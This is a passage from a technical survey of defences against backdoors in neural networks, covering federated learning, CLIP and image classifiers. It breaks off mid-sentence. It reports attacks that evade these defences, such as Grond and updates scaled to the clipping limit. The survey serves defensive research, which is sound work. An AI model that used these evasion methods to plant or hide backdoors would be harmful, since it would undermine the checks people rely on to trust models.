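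Clipping and noise also worked less well on models that predict the next word in Reddit comments, even with one attacker per round. Three backdoors that had worked 78% to 83% of the time still worked 55% to 60% of the time after clipping and weak noise. Accuracy was 17%, compared with 20% after clipping alone, a large loss on a task where even a good model is usually wrong. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) tested a backdoor that changes only the weights for a few rare words. This backdoor still worked about 75% of the time when the noise was strong enough to noticeably harm performance on the main task.

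### Removing outliers so that less noise is enough

FLAME is a defence that tries to remove the strongest malicious updates first, so that the noise has less to hide. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, divide each round into three steps:

1. The server compares the directions of the participants' models and looks for a cluster that contains more than half of them. It discards every model outside this cluster.
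2. It calculates the median norm $S_t$ of all the updates in round $t$ and shortens any remaining update that is longer. As long as most participants are honest, attackers can't push this limit above the normal range.
3. It averages what is left and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = \lambda S_t$, where $\lambda$ is a constant that the server chooses in advance.

Updates usually get shorter as training progresses, so the noise shrinks too. If the median norm falls from 10 to 2, the server adds one fifth as much noise.

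Nguyen and colleagues measured how much each step reduces the noise needed, using a network that detects attacks on internet-connected devices. Forty of the 100 participants were malicious. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), followed by the clean accuracy.

| Noise σ | Noise alone | After discarding outliers | After discarding outliers and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
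| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

Noise alone did not completely remove the backdoor until σ reached 0.10, where the network lost almost half its accuracy. With all three steps, σ = 0.01 was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

They also compared FLAME with ordinary differential privacy on three tasks, against an attack that keeps malicious updates close to honest ones.

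| Task | Clean accuracy with no attack | Clean accuracy and ASR with FLAME | Clean accuracy and ASR with differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 22.7% | 22.3%, 0% | 18.9%, 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 91.9%, 0% | 78.9%, 0% |
| Device traffic | 100% | 99.8%, 0% | 82.3%, 14.8% |

FLAME left accuracy within half a point of the attack-free level on every task, while differential privacy lowered accuracy by 4 to 18 points. Against two other attacks on CIFAR-10, FLAME reduced ASR to 4% and 0.5%, but clean accuracy was 5.0 and 3.7 points lower than in the undefended models. The paper also includes a proof that FLAME's noise is sufficient, but the proof relies on approximations and covers only linear models, so the evidence for deep networks is experimental.

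### Turning noise into a certificate

A certificate is a proof that a prediction cannot change if the attack stays within a stated size. CRFL, short for certifiably robust federated learning, was the first general method to provide one for backdoors in federated training. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, clip the whole model instead of each update. After averaging the updates in round $t$, the server has weights $w_t$. It shortens them if their norm exceeds a limit $\rho_t$,

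$$\mathrm{Clip}_{\rho_t}(w_t) = \frac{w_t}{\max(1, \lVert w_t \rVert / \rho_t)},$$

and then adds noise,

$$\tilde{w}_t = \mathrm{Clip}_{\rho_t}(w_t) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_t^2 I).$$

The participants start the next round from the noisy weights $\tilde{w}_t$. The clipping limit rises slowly during training so that the model can keep learning. After the last round, the server clips the weights but adds no noise to the stored model.

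To classify an input, the server makes $M$ noisy copies of the finished model and takes the label that most of them predict. Xie and colleagues used 1,000 copies with σ = 0.01. They trained only one model and used the same copies for every input, which takes much less computation than certification methods that train many models on separate parts of the data. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies a similar method to fine-tuning a single language model, adding noise only to the top layers.

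The proof compares the real training run with an imaginary one in which the attackers never poisoned their data. Because of the noise, each run leads to a cloud of possible models instead of a single one. If the centres of two such clouds are a distance $D$ apart, the standard measure of how much they differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

$$\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Doubling the noise therefore makes the distributions of the two noised models four times harder to tell apart by this measure. Clipping helps because two clipped models are at most $2\rho$ apart, so their distributions always overlap at least slightly. As a result, each honest round after the attack multiplies the bound on the divergence by $2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma_t) - 1$, which is less than 1.

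The last step concerns the vote. Suppose the winning label has a share of at least $p_A$ and every other label has at most $p_B$. The imaginary clean model must then choose the same label if the divergence between the clouds is below

$$-\log\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})^2\right).$$

A clearer win therefore allows a larger difference between the backdoored model and the clean one.

### One certified prediction

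Combining these steps gives a certified radius, the largest trigger for which the proof holds. With a single attacker it is

$$\mathrm{RAD} = \frac{\sigma}{aL}\sqrt{\frac{-\log\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}{2\Pi}}, \qquad a = p\,\gamma\,\tau\,\eta\,\frac{q}{n}.$$

The attack strength $a$ is the product of the attacker's weight $p$ in the average, the factor $\gamma$ by which the attacker enlarges the update, the number of local training steps $\tau$, the learning rate $\eta$ and the poisoned share $q/n$ of each batch. $L$ limits how much a change to a training example can alter the training step, and $\Pi$ is the product of the shrinking factors from the later honest rounds.

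The settings that Xie and colleagues used for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, give a worked example. There were 20 participants, so with equal weights $p$ is 0.05. The attacker enlarged the update tenfold after 30 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, with 5 poisoned examples in each batch of 100. This gives

$$a = 0.05 \times 10 \times 30 \times 0.001 \times 0.05 = 0.00075.$$

The attack came in round 10, when the limit ρ was 3. For the single-layer models in the paper, $L = \sqrt{2 + 2\rho + \rho^2}$, or about 4.12. The noise was σ = 0.01, so ρ was 300 times σ, which makes each shrinking factor, and therefore $\Pi$, practically 1. At these settings, further rounds of honest training add practically nothing to the radius, although in theory it grows without bound as training continues.

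Now suppose that 759 of the 1,000 noisy copies read an image as a 7 and 41 read it as a 1, with the remaining votes spread over other digits. The method allows for sampling error by moving each share about 5.9 points in the unfavourable direction, so $p_A$ is 0.70 and $p_B$ is 0.10. The logarithmic term is then 0.316, and

$$\mathrm{RAD} = \frac{0.01}{0.00075 \times 4.12}\sqrt{\frac{0.316}{2}} \approx 1.29.$$

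The radius, measured in the units of the input, limits the norm of the pattern that the attacker adds to each poisoned training example. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pattern that turns one black pixel white has a norm of 1, and a pattern that turns two white has a norm of 1.41. This certificate therefore covers a one-pixel trigger but not a two-pixel one. The triggers in the experiments were much fainter, with a norm of 0.1.

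With the same votes, a second identical attacker would halve the radius to 0.64. A single attacker who enlarged the update a hundredfold instead of tenfold would reduce the radius to 0.13. The paper's settings for EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten letters and digits, give a radius of 0.75, which is less than one full pixel.

### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate guarantees that the prediction matches the clean model's, but both can still be wrong. Xie and colleagues therefore report two measures for each radius. The certified rate is the share of test inputs whose certified radius is at least that large, and certified accuracy is the share that meet this condition and are also classified correctly.

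CRFL was tested on MNIST, EMNIST and a set of 1.8 million consumer loans. More training noise made it possible to certify robustness to larger triggers, but lowered accuracy. The paper plots this trade-off without giving figures for the accuracy loss or certified share at each noise level, so a defender would have to measure both. Most of the loss came from noise during training, and very little came from the final vote among noisy copies of the model.

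The proof also depends on conditions that a server can't check. To calculate the radius, the server has to assume how many attackers there are, how much they enlarge their updates and how much of their data is poisoned. The main theorem assumes that all the attackers attack in the same round and behave honestly in the others, though the paper outlines an extension to repeated attacks. The theorem also requires a convex training objective, which deep networks don't have. All the paper's experiments used logistic regression, which has a convex objective and a single layer of weights.

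The formula for $L$ compares training examples that have different features but the same label. The published radii therefore account only for the trigger pattern, although the attackers in the experiments also changed the labels. Covering both changes would require a different value of $L$.

### The 2023 re-test

Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, tested CRFL on deep networks using CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, with 20 participants, four of them malicious. On Tiny-ImageNet with σ = 0.001, two known attacks failed, but a newer one reached an ASR of nearly 100%. This attack alters a small share of the weights that matter little to the main task and adjusts the trigger to suit the model.

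The two older attacks failed against CRFL, but this is only weak evidence that CRFL works, because one of them also failed on Tiny-ImageNet in the same set-up when the server used no defence. On CIFAR-10, a simpler version of the newer attack, which only trained on poisoned data, still reached an ASR of 87% against CRFL after 50 rounds.

More noise stopped the newer attack in most rounds, but the model then lost nearly half its accuracy compared with plain averaging. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 71.7% on CIFAR-10 and 37.8% on Tiny-ImageNet, so losing nearly half would far exceed a 5-point budget on either. Fang and Chen still recommend CRFL as one of the two most helpful defences they tested, but only where accuracy is already high enough or matters less.

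These results don't contradict the certificate, because the experiments didn't meet the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes a convex training objective, but the Tiny-ImageNet network was an 18-layer ResNet, whose objective is not convex. The theorem also covers only one round of training on poisoned data, whereas the attackers could take part in many rounds and edit weights directly.

Even where the theorem applies, a σ of 0.001 gives very little protection. In the MNIST example, it would reduce the radius from 1.29 to 0.13 if the votes stayed the same. The Tiny-ImageNet trigger was a 4-by-4-pixel square, or 48 colour values. Changing each value by 0.1 gives a norm of 0.69, more than five times that radius. The guarantee does not rule out attacks whose trigger has a norm larger than the radius.

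### Attackers who know the defence

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) test these defences against worst-case attackers, who know the server's method, its settings and every honest update before sending their own. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 20 participants and looked for the smallest number of attackers that could break each defence.

| Defence | Attackers needed | ASR | Clean accuracy | ASR with eight attackers | Clean accuracy with eight attackers |
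|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% | 83.0% | 100.0% | 84.6% |
| Clipping updates | 1 | 90.5% | 87.9% | 100.0% | 86.3% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 82.2% | 98.3% | 80.1% |

Clipping failed against a single attacker who enlarged each update to exactly the clipping limit. A much lower limit would have stopped this attack, but it would also have shrunk honest updates and greatly reduced accuracy. FLAME did better against two attackers but failed against eight, and it lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. It is vulnerable to a group of attackers who each send a small change that resembles an honest update.

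These figures are much worse than FLAME's original results, but the attackers also knew much more. Such differences make results from separate papers hard to compare. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated backdoors, tries to solve this problem by standardising the data, attackers and measures.

Defences against backdoors may also fail against attackers who want to ruin the model. *FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested CRFL against several such attacks on CIFAR-10, with 10% of participants malicious. Under one of them, the model trained with CRFL reached 38% accuracy, compared with 74% for the paper's own defence.

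According to Fenaux and colleagues, clipping and outlier removal work well against large malicious changes but let small ones through. Fine-tuning on clean data removes small changes easily but can't undo large ones without damaging the model. A combination of FLAME and a form of fine-tuning withstood every attack they tried, including the worst case, but it requires the server to have its own clean data, which many federated systems lack. The main tests used 2,000 clean images.

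## Choosing the perturbation by optimisation instead of at random

Random weight noise usually ruins a network's useful behaviour before it removes the backdoor. A defender with a small set of clean images can instead use adversarial weight perturbation, which searches for the weight change that most harms performance on those images. In a backdoored network, this change tends to activate the backdoor even though none of the images contains the trigger, so it reveals which neurons the backdoor uses. The defender can then prune those neurons, or train the network until changes of that size no longer do much harm.

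### Setting off a backdoor without its trigger

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, perturbed whole neurons instead of single weights. If neuron $k$ has weights $w_k$ and bias $b_k$, and $h$ is the list of activations from the layer before, the perturbed neuron outputs

$$h_k = \phi\big((1+\delta_k)\, w_k \cdot h + (1+\xi_k)\, b_k\big),$$

where $\delta_k$ and $\xi_k$ are numbers between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. With a limit of $\varepsilon = 0.4$, a neuron's weights can all grow or shrink together by up to 40%, and its bias can do so separately. An 18-layer ResNet has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so the search has few numbers to set and needs little clean data.

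The defender picks the values that maximise the loss $L$ on clean images. The loss measures how wrong the network's answers are, and training normally reduces it:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi \,\in\, [-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n} L\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of neurons, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's weights or bias by that neuron's own factor.

Wu and Wang ran this search on three ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. One was clean, one had a BadNets backdoor, and one had a backdoor whose trigger varies from image to image. At the same limit ε, the backdoored networks always made more mistakes than the clean one. They also assigned most of the misclassified images to the target label, although no image contained a trigger.

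For example, suppose a neuron responds to the trigger. On a clean image, its weighted inputs add up to 1.0 and its bias is −1.2. The total is −0.2, so ReLU sets the output to zero and the neuron has no effect. If the search raises the weights by 40% and shrinks the bias by 40%, the total becomes 1.4 − 0.72 = 0.68. The neuron is now active, as it would be if the trigger were present, and it pushes the prediction towards the target label.

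The appendix to *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* rules out class imbalance as the reason backdoored networks are more sensitive to perturbation. BadNets relabels 5% of the images from the other classes as the target class, which leaves 7,250 training images in the target class and 4,750 in each of the others. A perturbed network might therefore predict the target class simply because it is the largest. However, a clean network trained on equally unbalanced data was hardly more sensitive than an ordinary clean network, and a network backdoored through correctly labelled, balanced data was more sensitive than both.

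### Adversarial neuron pruning

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) turns this sensitivity into a defence. It gives every neuron a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the neuron's weights, and looks for masks that keep the network accurate both with and without the worst perturbation:

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \Big[\alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\,\xi \,\in\, [-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

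The number α sets the balance between the two aims. At α = 1 only ordinary accuracy counts, and at α = 0 only accuracy under perturbation does. The defender solves the problem by alternating between the perturbation and the masks:

1. Set every mask to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean images and give each $\delta_k$ and $\xi_k$ a random starting value between −ε and ε.
3. Work out whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss, move it by ε in that direction, and cut off anything beyond the limit.
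4. Adjust the masks by one training step that reduces the bracketed sum, and keep them between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 2,000 times in the main experiments.
6. Set the weights of every neuron whose mask is below a threshold to zero, and restore all the other neurons to their original weights.

ANP keeps all the biases, because removing them would reduce clean accuracy further. It does no fine-tuning, so every weight in the final network is either zero or unchanged.

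Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's sum to a standard mean and spread across the batch, then multiplies the result by a trained scale γ and adds a trained shift β. If a perturbation makes the weights and bias 40% larger, the sum also becomes 40% larger, and the rescaling cancels the change. In these networks, Wu and Wang therefore perturb and mask γ and β instead of the weights and bias.

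The standard settings are ε = 0.4, α = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.2. With 500 clean images, ANP took about four minutes on a ResNet-18, compared with a minute and a half for ordinary fine-tuning. Wu and Wang tested it on CIFAR-10 against six attacks that had each worked on at least 92% of triggered images. The averages below cover all six.

| Clean images | Average accuracy cost | Average ASR afterwards | Highest ASR afterwards |
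|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 points | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 500 | 1.5 points | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 6.5 points | 2.1% | 5.7% |

With fewer clean images, ANP removed the backdoor about as well but reduced accuracy more. With 50 images, the average accuracy loss was more than 5 points.

Any α from 0.1 to 0.6 and any ε from 0.2 to 0.7 worked well against BadNets. Wu and Wang suggest that a defender who doesn't know the attack can plant a familiar backdoor in a practice network, tune α and ε on it, and reuse those values. The values don't always carry over between network designs. On MobileNet-V2, a small network for phones, the search failed to converge at ε = 0.4, so they halved it.

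The type of layer matters too. In a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, pruning two convolutional neurons cut the ASR from nearly 100% to 0.4% and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. Pruning 150 of the 512 neurons in the fully connected layer instead, where each neuron receives every output of the previous layer, lowered accuracy by 6.9 points and still left an ASR of 4.4%. The researchers suspect that a simple trigger depends mostly on neurons in the early layers.

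### What the search adds

Random changes mostly cancel out, as in the earlier last-layer example, so optimisation should help a lot here too. If the loss is equally sensitive to all 4,810 values of δ, and the perturbation is small enough for their effects to add up, the optimised perturbation raises the loss about 120 times ($\sqrt{3 \times 4810}$) as much as a typical random one. The advantage is smaller if a few neurons account for most of the sensitivity, and falls to about 1.7 times if a single neuron does. A backdoor might well come close to that case, so an experiment is still needed.

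Wu and Wang's ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what the part contributes, compares ANP with a version that has no perturbation (α = 1). Without perturbation, no mask came close to zero, and the ASR stayed high throughout the optimisation. Pruning the 5% of neurons with the lowest masks still removed the backdoor, but it reduced accuracy much more than ANP did because many of the pruned neurons were useful. This shows that perturbing the neurons helps to separate backdoor neurons from useful ones, but not that the perturbation has to be adversarial. A direct test would be to run ANP with random perturbations of the same size, which only requires skipping step 3.

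Varying the number of optimisation steps gives better evidence. Wu and Wang used 1, 2, 5 or 10 steps for each perturbation, with a small and a large perturbation limit. They tested against the Blended attack, which mixes a faint image into the whole picture.

| Steps per perturbation | ASR at ε = 0.1 | Clean accuracy at ε = 0.1 | ASR at ε = 0.4 | Clean accuracy at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% | 93.6% | 0.5% | 93.4% |
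| 2 | 13.4% | 93.1% | 1.3% | 94.1% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 93.0% | 5.3% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 92.7% | 31.3% | 94.3% |

At ε = 0.1, a more thorough search lowered the ASR from 65% to below 1% within the same size limit, so the direction of the perturbation matters a good deal. At ε = 0.4, a more thorough search made the defence worse. A perturbation that large can do damage through many neurons outside the backdoor, and a thorough search makes too many of them look suspicious. The defender therefore wants a perturbation just damaging enough to expose the backdoor and little else.

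### Masking weights when clean images are scarce

Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, found that ANP does badly in two situations. With only ten clean images, perturbing the network no longer biases its predictions towards the target label, so there is little signal for learning the masks. In a small network with batch normalisation, pruning a single neuron cuts off a whole channel of information. On a small VGG network with a BadNets backdoor, ANP lowered accuracy by 8.6 points even with 5,000 clean images.

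Their method, adversarial weight masking, makes three changes. It gives each weight its own mask and lets the final masks take any value between 0 and 1, so it can weaken a connection without removing it. It replaces the search over weights with a search over inputs, looking for one pattern Δ that causes the most mistakes when added to every clean image. Finally, it penalises large masks, which pushes more of them towards zero:

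$$\min_{m} \Big[\alpha L(x;\, m \odot w) + \beta \max_{\lVert \Delta \rVert_1 \le \tau} L(x+\Delta;\, m \odot w) + \gamma \lVert m \rVert_1\Big].$$

The limit τ applies to the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The pattern Δ acts as a stand-in for the unknown trigger.

Chai and Chen compared adversarial weight masking with ANP on five backdoored ResNets, using one clean image per class, ten in all. They count an ASR near 10%, the rate they expect from a clean network, as complete removal. Weight masking brought the ASR to between 9% and 11% on all five networks, while ANP left it between 14% and 76%. Average accuracy fell from 88% to 75% with weight masking and to 62% with ANP. Weight masking's 13-point loss is far too much for most purposes, but it shrank to about 3 points with 500 images.

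On the BadNets network with ten images, replacing ANP's neuron masks with soft weight masks cut the ASR from 34% to 10% and raised accuracy from 53% to 73%. Then adding a search for a trigger pattern raised accuracy to 80% but did not change the ASR. In this case, perturbing the weights was enough to find the backdoor, and ANP's problem was that it removed whole neurons.

### Fine-tuning against the worst nearby weights

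*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses adversarial perturbation to retrain the network's weights, whereas pruning leaves the surviving weights unchanged. The starting network had a Blended backdoor, 93.44% clean accuracy and an ASR of 97.71%. After 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images, its ASR was still 82.22% and its accuracy was 92.48%. The network already classified those images well, so fine-tuning hardly changed its weights.

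Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Zhu and colleagues' version, FT-SAM, solves

$$\min_{w} \max_{\lVert T_w^{-1} v \rVert \le \rho} L(w + v),$$

where $v$ is the perturbation, ρ limits its size, and $T_w$ is a diagonal matrix holding the absolute values of the weights. Dividing by $T_w$ measures each change relative to the weight it affects, so large weights can move further. Each training step has two parts. The method first estimates the worst perturbation from the gradient $\nabla L$, which gives the slope of the loss for each weight,

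$$v = \rho\, \frac{T_w^2\, \nabla L(w)}{\lVert T_w \nabla L(w) \rVert},$$

and then computes the gradient again at the perturbed weights and uses it to update the original ones:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\, \nabla L(w + v),$$

where η is the learning rate. The perturbation itself never stays in the network. It only changes the point at which the method measures the slope.

If two weights, 2.0 and 0.1, have equal gradients and ρ is 0.1, FT-SAM moves the large weight by 0.20, or 10% of its size, and the small one by 0.0005, or 0.5%. Zhu and colleagues want this imbalance because they found that the neurons most affected by a trigger tend to have the largest weights. FT-SAM perturbs those neurons most, and the training that follows shrinks their weights.

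On the same Blended network and the same 2,500 images, FT-SAM reached 92.44% accuracy and an ASR of 4.91%. Ordinary fine-tuning had lowered accuracy by almost exactly the same amount but left most of the backdoor in place. Zhu and colleagues set ρ to 2 on CIFAR-10, which allows a typical change of only about 0.06% per weight in a network of 11 million weights, and random noise of that size would have practically no effect.

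Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM lowered the average ASR from 96% to 2.5%. Average clean accuracy rose slightly, but only because two of the backdoored networks started at about 84% and fine-tuning raised their accuracy. For the other eight, clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.5 points. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images, the average ASR fell to 1.2%, and clean accuracy fell by 4.2 points from only 56%.

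Fine-tuning with a direct penalty on weight size also shrinks large weights. Zhu and colleagues found that this weakened backdoors somewhat, but the right penalty strength differed between attacks, and removing a backdoor completely usually caused a large drop in accuracy. The benefit of FT-SAM therefore doesn't come from smaller weights alone.

### Detecting the backdoor first

ANP and FT-SAM alter every network they treat, including clean ones. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), short for "backdoors activated by adversarial neuron noise", first uses the perturbation to decide whether treatment is necessary. It applies the same kind of neuron perturbation as Wu and Wang, with 30 search steps and 500 clean images on CIFAR-10. Because the outcome varied with the random starting point, BAN adds a second stage that learns which of the features entering the last layer are necessary for correct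 answers, then switches them off. In a backdoored network, the remaining features send a large share of clean images to one label.

In tests on 360 networks of three designs, 60 of them clean, BAN classified 350 correctly. All ten errors were missed backdoors, so a defender who ran BAN first would have avoided any accuracy loss from repairing clean networks.

To repair the network, BAN fine-tunes it on the ordinary loss plus half the loss under adversarial neuron noise. Xu and colleagues compared this with plain fine-tuning at the same settings, which isolates the effect of the noise term. The averages cover five attacks on a ResNet-18, with 2,500 clean images.

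| | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 93.8% | 99.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 93.4% | 38.8% |
| Fine-tuning with adversarial neuron noise | 92.4% | 2.2% |

Adding the noise term lowered accuracy by one further point and removed nearly all of the backdoor that plain fine-tuning had left. It did less well on a Swin Transformer, a network that processes an image in patches. After the repair, the Blended backdoor still worked on 26% of triggered images, and accuracy fell by 6.3 points.

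### Perturb and Recover for image–text models

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings, so that a picture's embedding is close to those of captions that describe it. To classify a picture, the user compares its embedding with those of captions such as "an image of a banana". Developers train such models on hundreds of millions of picture-caption pairs from the web, so nobody can check all the data, and retraining from scratch is very expensive.

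Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, clean such models by forcing their embeddings away from those of the poisoned version. Let $f$ be the image encoder during cleaning and $f_0$ the poisoned one. For a batch of $B$ images, the average squared distance between their embeddings is

$$S_{\text{img}} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \lVert f(x_i) - f_0(x_i) \rVert^2,$$

and $S_{\text{txt}}$ is the same quantity for captions. The training loss is

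$$L = L_{\text{CLIP}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{1}[S_{\text{img}} \le \tau]\, S_{\text{img}} + \mathbb{1}[S_{\text{txt}} \le \tau]\, S_{\text{txt}}\big).$$

$L_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the normal loss, which rewards matching pictures with their own captions. $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 while the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Training therefore pushes the embeddings away until the distance passes τ, and after that only restores performance. The method optimises the weights to change the model's outputs and does not limit how far the weights move.

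All embeddings have length 1, so the squared distance between an old embedding and its new version equals 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, and lies between 0 and 4. The chosen threshold of τ = 2.15 corresponds to an average cosine of about −0.08, so the new embeddings are, on average, roughly at right angles to the old ones.

Minimising the loss doesn't guarantee that training removes the backdoor, so the case for Perturb and Recover depends on experiments. $L_{\text{CLIP}}$ depends only on the positions of picture and caption embeddings relative to each other. If training rotated both sets of embeddings in the same way, it could satisfy the threshold while leaving every match unchanged, including the match between a triggered picture and "banana".

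Singh and colleagues planted backdoors in CLIP by fine-tuning it on 400,000 image-text pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned. They then cleaned it with 250,000 other pairs, about 1/1,600 as many as OpenAI used to train CLIP. The image encoder was a 50-layer ResNet, and they measured accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, before and after | ASR, before and after |
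|---|---|---|
| Patch of random noise | 57.5%, 53.3% | 99.2%, 6.3% |
| Patch of coloured stripes | 57.6%, 53.0% | 99.8%, 42.4% |
| Noise over the whole picture | 57.7%, 53.6% | 99.4%, 0.0% |
| Stripes over the whole picture | 57.6%, 53.5% | 95.6%, 0.1% |
| Faint triangles | 57.4%, 52.9% | 85.7%, 10.3% |
| The word "Watermarked" | 56.9%, 53.4% | 95.6%, 18.1% |
| Slight warping | 57.7%, 54.4% | 99.2%, 0.0% |
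| Patch optimised for this model | 58.6%, 53.4% | 98.8%, 30.4% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 4.2 points, or about 7% of the answers the model had been getting right. The method removed some backdoors completely and others only partly. The striped patch was the hardest to remove, even though Singh and colleagues had used it to choose τ. They picked a value that matched the accuracy of CleanCLIP, an earlier defence that fine-tunes on heavily altered pictures and captions. At that accuracy, CleanCLIP left an ASR of 62%.

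A higher τ removes more of the backdoor but also lowers accuracy more. Raising the learning rate has a similar effect on CleanCLIP, reducing its ASR for the striped patch to 17% and its accuracy to 49.8%. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the weights moving further from their poisoned values, not to CleanCLIP's own loss. Distance from the poisoned model seems to matter in both methods, and the separate perturbation term lets the defender control it.

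The method also works with computer-generated data. On a CLIP model with a vision transformer as its image encoder, using 250,000 real pairs reduced the ASR of the striped patch only from 99% to 50% and lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. Using 500,000 computer-generated pairs reduced the ASR to 3.7% but lowered accuracy by 11.8 points.

### How the results have held up

Later tests of ANP disagree widely, even about the same attack. Four papers ran it against Blended backdoors on CIFAR-10, using 18-layer ResNets.

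| Test of ANP against Blended | Clean accuracy, before and after | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang, 2021 | 94.8%, 93.4% | 0.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2023 | 93.4%, 93.0% | 57.4% |
| Xu and colleagues, 2024 | 94.6%, 94.2% | 97.2% |
| *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, 2025 | 94.4%, 93.6% | 0.3% |

Zhu and colleagues used a different trigger image and blended it in more faintly, which may explain part of the gap. Xu and colleagues used random noise as the trigger, as Wu and Wang had, with the same strength, the same share of poisoned images and ANP's default settings, yet ANP barely weakened the backdoor. The two tests in which ANP failed also had the smallest accuracy losses, about 0.4 points, so it may have pruned too few neurons, and the threshold is a likely cause. Zhu and colleagues reported that the recommended value of 0.2 failed to remove backdoors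 and raised it to 0.4, but across their ten attacks the ASR after ANP still ranged from 0.2% to 97%. A defender therefore can't judge from steady accuracy alone whether ANP has removed a backdoor.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tests ANP and FT-SAM against 12 published attacks on CIFAR-10, with 500 clean images. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.9 points with ANP and 1.8 with FT-SAM. ANP brought the ASR below 10% for eight attacks but left it between 24% and 68% for the other four. The 68% was for a version of Blended designed to escape detection, against which ANP also lowered accuracy by 6.3 points. FT-SAM brought the ASR below 6% for ten attacks and to between 22% and 24% for the other two.

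FT-SAM was much less reliable on larger images. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it cut the ASR to about 2% or less for five of eight published attacks, but the other three still worked on 76%, 83% and 99% of triggered images. On German traffic signs, it removed six of eight backdoors almost completely but lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 7.4 points. The average loss was only 0.3 points in Zhu and colleagues' own traffic-sign tests, which used five times as many clean images.

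AdvDoor and Narcissus, two of the three attacks that survived on ImageNet, optimise their triggers on a separately trained network to exploit features that ordinary networks already use. These triggers may sometimes fool a clean network, as those of Eggen and colleagues did, so part of the remaining attack success rate may not come from the backdoor.

The paper also introduces Grond, an attack designed to survive this family of defences. ANP and FT-SAM both work best when a backdoor depends on a few conspicuous neurons, but Grond spreads its backdoor across many. With 5% of the training data poisoned, its ASR on CIFAR-10 was 98% before any defence, 94% after ANP and 80% after FT-SAM. ANP lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points and FT-SAM by 1.4, about as much as when they succeed.

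## Fine-pruning

Fine-pruning is older than adversarial neuron pruning and needs only a record of which neurons are inactive on clean inputs, rather than a search for the weight change that exposes a backdoor. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) started from the BadNets finding that some neurons activate only when the trigger is present. They saw the same pattern in face and speech recognition networks, and took it as a sign that a backdoor uses capacity the normal task does not use.

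### Prune first, then fine-tune

The defence has four steps:

1. Run the clean set through the network and record the average activation of every neuron in a late layer.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average, measure clean accuracy, and go on to the next quietest.
3. Stop when clean accuracy has fallen by the accuracy budget.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on the clean set.

In a convolutional layer, "neuron" here means a whole channel, the output of one filter across the image.

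Deleting a neuron is also a weight perturbation, because setting a weight $w$ to zero is the same as adding $-w$ to it. Recording the neurons' activations on clean images lets a defender choose harmless deletions instead of zeroing weights at random. If a neuron outputs zero on every clean image, removing it doesn't change the network's answers on those images.

Suppose 76 of a layer's 256 neurons are active on clean images, and the backdoor uses ten of the other 180. Deleting the 180 least active neurons removes the whole backdoor and nothing useful. Deleting 180 at random has less than a 3% chance of removing all ten, and on average it also destroys 53 of the 76 useful neurons. But the activations only show which neurons the clean task doesn't need, not which ones the backdoor uses.

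Fine-tuning alone may leave quiet neurons as they are. For a neuron with incoming weights $w_k$, bias $b_k$ and output $a_k$, the gradient that training uses to adjust the weights is

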